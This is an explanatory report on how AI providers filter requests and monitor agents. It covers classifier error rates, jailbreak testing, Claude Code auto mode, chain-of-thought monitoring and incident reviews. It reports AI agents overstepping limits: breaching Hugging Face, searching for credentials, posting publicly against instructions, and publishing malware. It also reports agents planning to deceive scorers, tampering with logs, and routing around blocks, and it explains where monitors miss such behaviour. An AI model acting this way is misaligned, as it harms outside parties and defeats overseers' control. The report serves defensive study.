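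A wide margin also limits what an attacker can gain by rewriting a request until it scores lower. The cost rule omits this benefit because it treats each request as fixed. With such a margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that was probably harmless. Anthropic considers the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor in this way.

In biology, the company went further and blocked almost everything at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was because misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Neither post quantifies the harm from a miss or a false alarm.

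The expected harm from a harmful request that the monitor misses is hard to estimate. It is the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that this one answer makes the attack possible. Most missed requests probably make no difference, because the person lacks the equipment, gives up or could have found the answer elsewhere. For a biological weapon, the damage is enormous and the chance is tiny, and nobody has good data on either.

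Estimates of the harm from a miss can differ widely, as a case from June 2026 shows. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By that measure, the miss gave attackers nothing new, and Anthropic considered it almost harmless to the public. But after the US government learned of the researchers' report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone on June 12. Fable 5, its leading product, was unavailable for nearly three weeks, until July 1.

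The harm from a false alarm depends on whom it affects. A student who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model loses little, but a security team that loses its best tool during an intrusion may lose a great deal. If the delay leaves a flaw unrepaired, the false alarm may even help an attacker. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) notes that customers depend on these safeguards but do not operate them, since Anthropic alone sets their scope and sensitivity. False alarms can also hurt the provider by driving customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

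### False alarms over a long session

A false positive rate that seems negligible for one request can matter for an agent that makes hundreds. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in a session of 200 requests is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

To keep that chance down to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 request in 20,000.

In practice, errors are correlated, because successive requests in a session share most of their content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. So material the user never typed can cause a block. A user who returns to Fable 5 after a block may trigger the same safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation.

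Correlation changes who gets the false alarms, but not how many there are on average. At a rate of 0.1% per request, sessions of 200 requests average 0.2 false flags each, however the flags are distributed. If each affected session had ten false flags, only 2% of sessions would be affected. Most programmers would then never notice the monitor, while someone analysing a folder of malware samples might have to stop every few minutes, and would probably have the same trouble the next day.

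One provider's figure for sessions is hard to compare with another's figure for requests, because the conversion depends on how long sessions are and how flags cluster within them. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. If every session had 50 requests and all flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests. With longer sessions or more clustering, the same 5% could correspond to a quite different share of requests.

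### Why misses are harder to count

Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of requests that a monitor flags is almost the same as its false positive rate. In the example, the monitor flags 10,095 of 10 million requests, or 0.101%, and its false positive rate is 0.1%. A provider that keeps the classifier's results can therefore track false alarms by counting flags, even for a zero-data-retention customer. Users also report false alarms, but a criminal who gets working ransomware from a model doesn't report that the monitor missed it.

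Reading unflagged traffic to find misses is impractical when harm is this rare. In the example, 5 of the nearly 10 million unflagged requests each day are harmful. A reviewer choosing at random would read about 2 million requests for each miss found, and a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one. Providers therefore estimate recall mostly from tests in which they already know which requests are harmful.

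A monitor can get a perfect score on such a test and still miss some harmful requests in use. Suppose it catches all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all (0.99³⁰⁰). At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1%. With no misses in n tests, the upper limit at that confidence level is approximately 3 ÷ n, so a provider that wants to show a miss rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests with no misses.

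Even then, the tests have to be independent and representative of what attackers will send. Three hundred paraphrases of one jailbreak are closer to a single test than to 300 independent ones. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that an outside partner had found no case of the model complying with a harmful single-message request about cyber attacks, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The launch post doesn't give the number of requests, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on how often the model would comply. Anthropic also reported that a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but hours of effort can't be converted into a number of independent attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

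Published scores can also mislead because harmful requests are far more common in many test sets than in live traffic. The monitor in the example would have an F1 score of 97% on a test set in which half the requests were harmful. With the same error rates, it would score about 2% on its own traffic, where 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful.

### Performance on unfamiliar data

Error rates can change with the material, as they did for the simplest Gemini probe on very long prompts and for Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter on specialist chemistry questions.

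Several recent studies tested guard models, which are language models or smaller classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.3 percentage points.

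The sample of 145 is small, but the margin of error around the 34% is only about 8 points, so chance cannot explain the drop. The study suggests that Qwen3Guard may have learned the peculiarities of public test sets, or even trained on some of the same prompts. Its accuracy varied by just one point when the researchers presented prompts in seven different templates, so a buyer who tested only for that kind of stability would have thought it very reliable.

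Small detectors built for a single purpose can fail even more completely. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested DeBERTa-v3-PI, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection. Its F1 score was 0.721 on jailbreaks similar to its training data and 0.004 on jailbreaks from a different source. Two broader guard models, Granite-Guardian and WildGuard-7B, scored about 0.90 on that second set but were slower, taking 65 and 418 milliseconds per sample respectively.

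Differences in language and spelling can also cause failures. One detector in the study scored 0.085 on deliberately obfuscated text, which the study attributes to a tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) trained on clean English. Attackers can obfuscate text, and customers may produce unfamiliar tokens by accident when they mix languages or paste damaged text from scanned documents.

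A guard model may score zero simply because its categories don't cover what is being tested. Llama-Guard-3-1B scored zero on every jailbreak set in the same study because none of its 14 categories of unsafe content covers prompt injection, and retraining it on more examples of those categories would not help. A buyer should therefore compare a guard model's categories with the harms that matter before looking at its scores.

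Performance does not always drop sharply when a guard model is tested on prompts from a collection it wasn't trained on. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard model that scored an F1 of 87.5% on one collection of prompts after training on that collection, and 82.1% after training on a different one.

These results vary too much to predict how a particular guard model will perform on a particular company's traffic. The company has to test the model on its own prompts. Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts, so only the company can run this test on past traffic.

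### Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

Many users first encountered false alarms regularly with Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the system sends the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This happens automatically in Anthropic's consumer and coding apps. Businesses that use the API have to set up the rerouting themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

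A false alarm does less harm when a weaker model answers the flagged request, so the cost rule justifies a lower threshold, and Anthropic set one. Its figure of under 5% of sessions includes correct flags as well as false ones, and averages people who never mention biology or security with people who do so all day.

For some specialists, the rate was much higher. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told the trade publication CSO that his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8, according to longform.social. Those were one person's initial tests, but Anthropic also tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) without switching models. Andrej Karpathy,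 an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The fallback also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not test it fully because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score would have measured Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

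AI researchers objected most to an initially hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which restricted some work on developing advanced language models without telling users when it applied. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company nevertheless decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

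Anthropic changed the filters several times in the following months.

| When, in 2026 | Change | Effect, by Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | New cyber classifier after the Amazon report | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, with more false alarms in routine coding |
| August | Rewritten biology rules and retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
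| September | Fable 5.1, which may search for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |
| By November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August change, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology mostly stopped triggering the filter, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

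The September figure reflects both better detection and a change of policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, but acknowledges that part of it came from permitting requests to find software vulnerabilities, which the classifier was previously meant to block. Both changes reduce interruptions, but only better detection means the classifier has become more accurate.

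Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in early testing across three of Anthropic's products, cyber blocks fell by about another 60% with Fable 5.2 and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The percentages cover only blocks, so they don't show whether the safeguards miss more than they used to, which is harder to measure.

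Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the remaining interruptions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some users also pay for false alarms. As of September, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology, distillation and language-model-development classifiers blocked before any answer began, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It did not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic said false positive rates were lowest in the categories it charged for, which implies they were higher in cybersecurity.

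### Access for vetted users

Even a better classifier cannot distinguish an attacker from a defender when both send exactly the same words. Trusted-access programmes instead use information about the user. An organisation applies, the provider checks who it is and what it does, and approved users get a model with looser filters.

Vetting could justify blocking a request from one user and answering it for another, even if the classifier could not tell the two requests apart. Suppose that 2% of members of the public who ask for a working exploit intend harm, compared with 0.02% of vetted security workers who ask for one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should block requests with a probability of harm above about 0.1%. It should therefore block the request from the public and answer it for the vetted workers.

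The argument weakens if a miss inside the programme is worse than one outside it. Vetted users get more dangerous help, and so does anyone who steals one of their accounts. If a miss there were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.01%, and the provider should block the vetted workers' request as well. A programme therefore depends on how well the provider checks applicants and how well vetted users protect their accounts.

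Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program first offered looser filters on its Opus and Sonnet models. In August 2026, Anthropic announced plans in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to extend the programme to more sensitive work and then to Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the expanded programme launched on October 6 with three levels of access. This was nearly four months after Fable 5 first interrupted security workers. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Mythos with biology filters designed for professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place.

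Restricting the task can sometimes replace vetting the user. According to Help Net Security, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they are not in the Cyber Verification Program. These customers get help finding and fixing flaws without general access to the model's attack capabilities.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval at the Daybreak Blue level covers only a particular person or service, project and model, and the specialist models at the Daybreak Red level need separate approval. OpenAI says its monitors are still being calibrated and may flag legitimate security work. For customers with zero data retention, it adds checks on individual requests, which can return an error even after an answer has started to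 stream.

A security firm that wants both looser filters and zero retention has to arrange them separately. OpenAI's approval for cyber work does not include zero retention. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, but eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero retention can keep it until Anthropic's system for monitoring data in the customer's own storage is available.

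## Monitoring what agents do

A developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a program. The agent finds some on her team's shared server and issues a command to delete them. A content filter would not flag this common command, because it contains no malware or weapons advice. But the developer may have meant only the copies on her own computer, and her colleagues may still need the ones on the server.

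Anthropic adapted this case from a log of its own agents' mistakes and uses it in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* to explain the design of its action monitor.

Whether such an action does harm depends on its target and on what the user authorised, and the command may show neither. A monitor needs the user's instruction, because deleting the shared branches would be fine if the developer had asked for exactly that. It also needs the agent's permissions, including which servers and storage belong to the organisation, because a command that sends a file to the company's own storage may differ by a single address from one that sends it to a stranger. The monitor should be given the complete proposed action, with the contents of any script it runs. It also needs the earlier steps, since an agent may write a script and run it ten steps later with a command that contains only the script's name.

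Ordinary access controls solve only part of this problem. In another case from the log, an agent that met a login error started searching configuration files for other credentials. A server accepts a valid credential regardless of why its owner created it, so it can't detect that the agent shouldn't be using that credential for this task.

An agent may overstep because it is too eager to finish the job, misjudges how much a command affects, follows instructions planted in a web page, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said it was not seeing the last of these in practice. An action monitor can block the action without identifying the cause.

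### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and some switched them off. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier instead.

Auto mode allows many actions without sending them to the classifier. It allows tools that only read or search, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the developer can review them through version control. It also keeps the user's standing permissions, except for broad ones that would let the agent run any code. Many users had set up these broad permissions for convenience, and keeping them would have exempted the most dangerous commands from the check. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

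The classifier is a general language model given a written policy. In the version Anthropic described, the model is Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes everything else the agent wrote, so that a claim such as "the user already approved this" cannot influence the verdict. It also removes tool results, because any planted instructions would appear there.

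Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether a search returned the job's number or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing the alternatives. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it was also given the agent's prose and the tool results. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

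The policy combines fixed instructions with three parts that a customer can edit: which systems to trust, what to block and what to allow as an exception. By default, only the code repository in use is trusted. More than twenty rules cover actions such as mass deletion, sending data to outside systems, disabling logs and changing shared systems. A general request does not count as consent to every step taken to fulfil it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

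The classifier is a two-stage cascade. In the first stage, a model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the first stage flags the action for blocking, the model reconsiders the action in a second stage with written reasoning. Both stages use the same model and almost the same input, so the second can reuse most of the first's calculations.

When the second stage confirms a block, the action does not run. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead.

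A probe scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. The classifier also checks work that one agent delegates to another. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the second agent, so everything in them seems authorised. The classifier checks the task when the first agent hands it over, then checks the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results.

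### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
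| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On ordinary traffic, the second stage cuts false blocks from about 850 to about 40. It also overrules some correct blocks, so misses increase. Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the base rate of harmful actions, which Anthropic does not give. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, the second stage would let through one more harmful action for about every 800 interruptions it prevented. By the rule for setting thresholds, it would be worth having unless a miss was more than about 800 times as bad as an interruption.

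The 17% represents about 9 actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, so better detection of dangerous commands would not fix them. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the policy but found no version that did more good than harm.

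Even at 0.4%, a session with 200 such actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. In auto mode, though, a false block usually requires only one retry.

A separate stress test produced far worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an unsigned summary, describes 128 scenarios that varied factors such as how many objects a command affected and how critical the environment was. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode does not send to its classifier, but among those it does send, the miss rate was still 70.3%. A language model first judged which actions exceeded the agent's authority and people checked its judgements, but others might judge differently. The scenarios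 were also artificial, so the 81% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. The gap between 17% and 81% nevertheless suggests that a miss rate depends heavily on which actions the testers choose.

### Comparison with human approval

Even a monitor that misses many dangerous actions can improve on a person who approves everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a relevant study, published a week before auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on August 14. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command.

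Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers had no code of their own at risk, so a developer working on a live payment system might review requests more carefully. However, Claude Code's usage data suggest that inattention is common. Users approve 97% of individual requests, yet they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People may be much better at reviewing a plan than at reviewing a long series of individual commands.

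Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Both rates apply only to flagged sessions.

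Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented examples of dangerous actions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the target of an action, including whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

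Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude models against planted instructions, and none of the 720 attacks on each of three models succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without it. The test provides better evidence for Auto-review, the action monitor in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access to tools and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. OpenAI released a newer version of the monitor shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

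On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. The company says it used the findings from these tests to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the figures come from Claude Code, and the classifier may perform differently on agents' actions in other apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

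### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually another language model, checks this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to deceive someone or get around a restriction.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions do not. An agent that copies a customer file may be making a backup or preparing to send the file elsewhere, and the two look the same until the file is sent. If the agent has written down its plan, a monitor can intervene before then.

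Auto mode's classifier ignores the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic sees as grounds for monitoring both reasoning and actions. An action monitor can block a rule-breaking action even when the model hides its intentions, and the reasoning may reveal a harmful plan when every action looks innocent.

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, is some evidence that agents' reasoning is worth monitoring. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that agents often wrote explicitly about wanting to deceive the software that scored the test. At least 20% of the agents they studied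 expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, even though it would have exposed the plan.

This also raises a doubt about action monitors, which depend on an accurate record of what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its scoring software and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may refer to different copies of the record, since Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. In either case, a monitor should get its record from a source that the agent cannot change.

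Chain-of-thought monitors can miss problems because a model may act on considerations it never writes down. Training can make this worse. If a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid giving such rewards, but both have done so by accident.

OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models that preceded GPT-5.5. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect problems from the reasoning), but OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces similar accidents to configuration errors. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to make such accidents less likely.

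In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Organisations that use Astra therefore have more reason to check its actions as well as its reasoning.

### Three cases from inside the companies

Several incidents in 2026 tested the companies' monitoring of their own agents. None of the cases below was a customer deployment.

| Case | Setting | Was a monitor running? | Did it flag the problem? | Did anyone act in time? |
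|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use | Yes | OpenAI noticed the behaviour during monitored use | Partly: it paused access, but after an unauthorised public post |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's internal test | Security monitoring, yes; chain-of-thought monitoring mostly covered other work | Yes, on June 27, July 5 and July 19 | No |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Tests in an outside partner's environment | Mostly reviews of samples afterwards | Later searches found the incidents | No |

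OpenAI built a general-purpose research model that could work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model once published results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post them only in an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method it described. Monitoring did not prevent the post, but it helped prevent a repeat, because OpenAI paused the model and studied what had gone wrong.

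Checking each action separately can also miss problems. In another case, an automated control blocked one step, and the model then tried to get the same result through other steps. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the entire run so far and assesses where it is leading. If the monitor detects an attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

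OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement looks generous for one command they missed, which would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, in July, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

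### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had more than one chance to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The test was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

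According to OpenAI's report, an internal team noticed around May 26 that an agent was using such a channel and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert about unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and discovered that agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

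An outage and another alert followed on July 4 and 5. Responders found that agents had taken administrative control of an internal service. They shut the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

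The attack compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's next alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a breach. About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, and during that time agents extended their access inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20.

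Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The June alert is the clearest example of the failure to act, because the monitor worked and people investigated. A test of hacking skill should produce activity that looks like hacking, which perhaps made the alert easier to dismiss. To tell whether the agents had gone too far, the responders needed to compare the scanning with the limits of the test.

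OpenAI had long used chain-of-thought monitoring on its internal coding agents, but had used it less on research work such as this test. The company says the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well a monitor would do against something new, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if the team had responded differently from how it did in June. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

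OpenAI also ran Codex's Auto-review on records from the incident. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The content filters in OpenAI's products would also have flagged the agents' hacking, but they would have flagged the legitimate test answers too. OpenAI had switched those filters off to measure how well the models could hack. In such a test, a monitor needs a list of the permitted targets to distinguish the exercise from a real attack.

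### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It added a fourth in a later assessment. In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an error in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests.

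Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to intervene if a monitor had raised an alarm. However, Anthropic had concentrated its monitoring on other work. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Offline review depends heavily on finding the right records, as the search for past incidents showed. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed another set of transcripts involving internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. That set included the fourth incident, from January.

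Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in stages. The first selected the 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The search was possible because the company still had the records. If a customer's agent had caused the January incident under 30-day retention, the provider would have deleted the content by August. Under zero data retention, it would never have stored the content.

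Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions in real time | Caught the behaviour "reliably" |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode classifiers | Would have blocked two |
| New offline chain-of-thought monitors | Would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident |

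The incident that the monitor missed concerned Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated while it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The monitor accepted that the environment was simulated and concluded that nobody was really being harmed.

Researchers at Anthropic doubted the explanation. They replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in auto mode by hiding the agent's own words from the classifier, but auto mode would also have missed one of the three incidents.

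Three incidents are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Anthropic knew about them when it built the newest monitors. Anthropic's replications with newer models give a better idea of how much harmful behavior monitors still need to catch. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, although the simulation may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

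### Changes to the monitoring

After the incidents, both companies extended monitoring to work that had received little of it. Anthropic built a classifier that monitors tests for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now covers higher-risk training, where Anthropic had to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier. Offline review now covers most other internal use of Anthropic's most advanced agents.

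Anthropic also asked outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. In the July incidents, the instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, so even a good monitor would have had no stated limit to compare the actions with. Testers should also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because an order still holds if the connection is misconfigured.

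OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring towards every internal task in which a model can use tools, including training and testing. The monitors look for behaviour such as deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company paused some of its training for two weeks while it expanded this coverage and strengthened its research systems.

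The companies' monitors now differ mainly in how much they examine and how quickly they can stop an agent.

| | Claude Code auto mode | OpenAI's monitor for long-running models | OpenAI's wider chain-of-thought monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on | Customers' and Anthropic's coding agents | A model in limited internal use | Internal work with tools, with full coverage as the goal |
| Examines | Each risky action, with the user's messages and earlier actions | The whole run so far | Reasoning, actions and sequences of activity |
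| When it finds a problem | Blocks the action before it runs | Pauses the session and alerts the user | Notifies staff, ideally within 30 minutes |
| Published evidence | Error rates on several sets of actions | A small replay, without error rates | A retrospective estimate for one incident |

An agent that can issue several commands a minute can do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI's approach suits harms that develop over hours, as the Hugging Face attack did, but it could not recall a file that an agent had already sent. Auto mode can stop the file from being sent, but it makes the agent wait while it checks each risky action.

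OpenAI also now expects its on-call teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, its responders had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own reviews. Its automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms and left the environments in use too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

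## Finding misuse spread over many requests and accounts

A content filter checks one exchange at a time, and an action monitor checks at most one agent's run. If neither keeps a record, they can't link a new session or a second account to what the same person did earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Network administrators ask such questions every day, and only the combination suggests an attack.

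OpenAI also mentions people who coordinate across accounts, who can divide the work so that no single account attracts attention. A monitor without memory has trouble detecting this, as well as repeated probing and stolen credentials, which Anthropic has found in some cases of attempted misuse.

### From stored traffic to an investigator

To find these patterns, a provider stores traffic, summarises it, groups similar items, links accounts that seem related, scores the results and passes the strongest cases to a person. The best-documented early example is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

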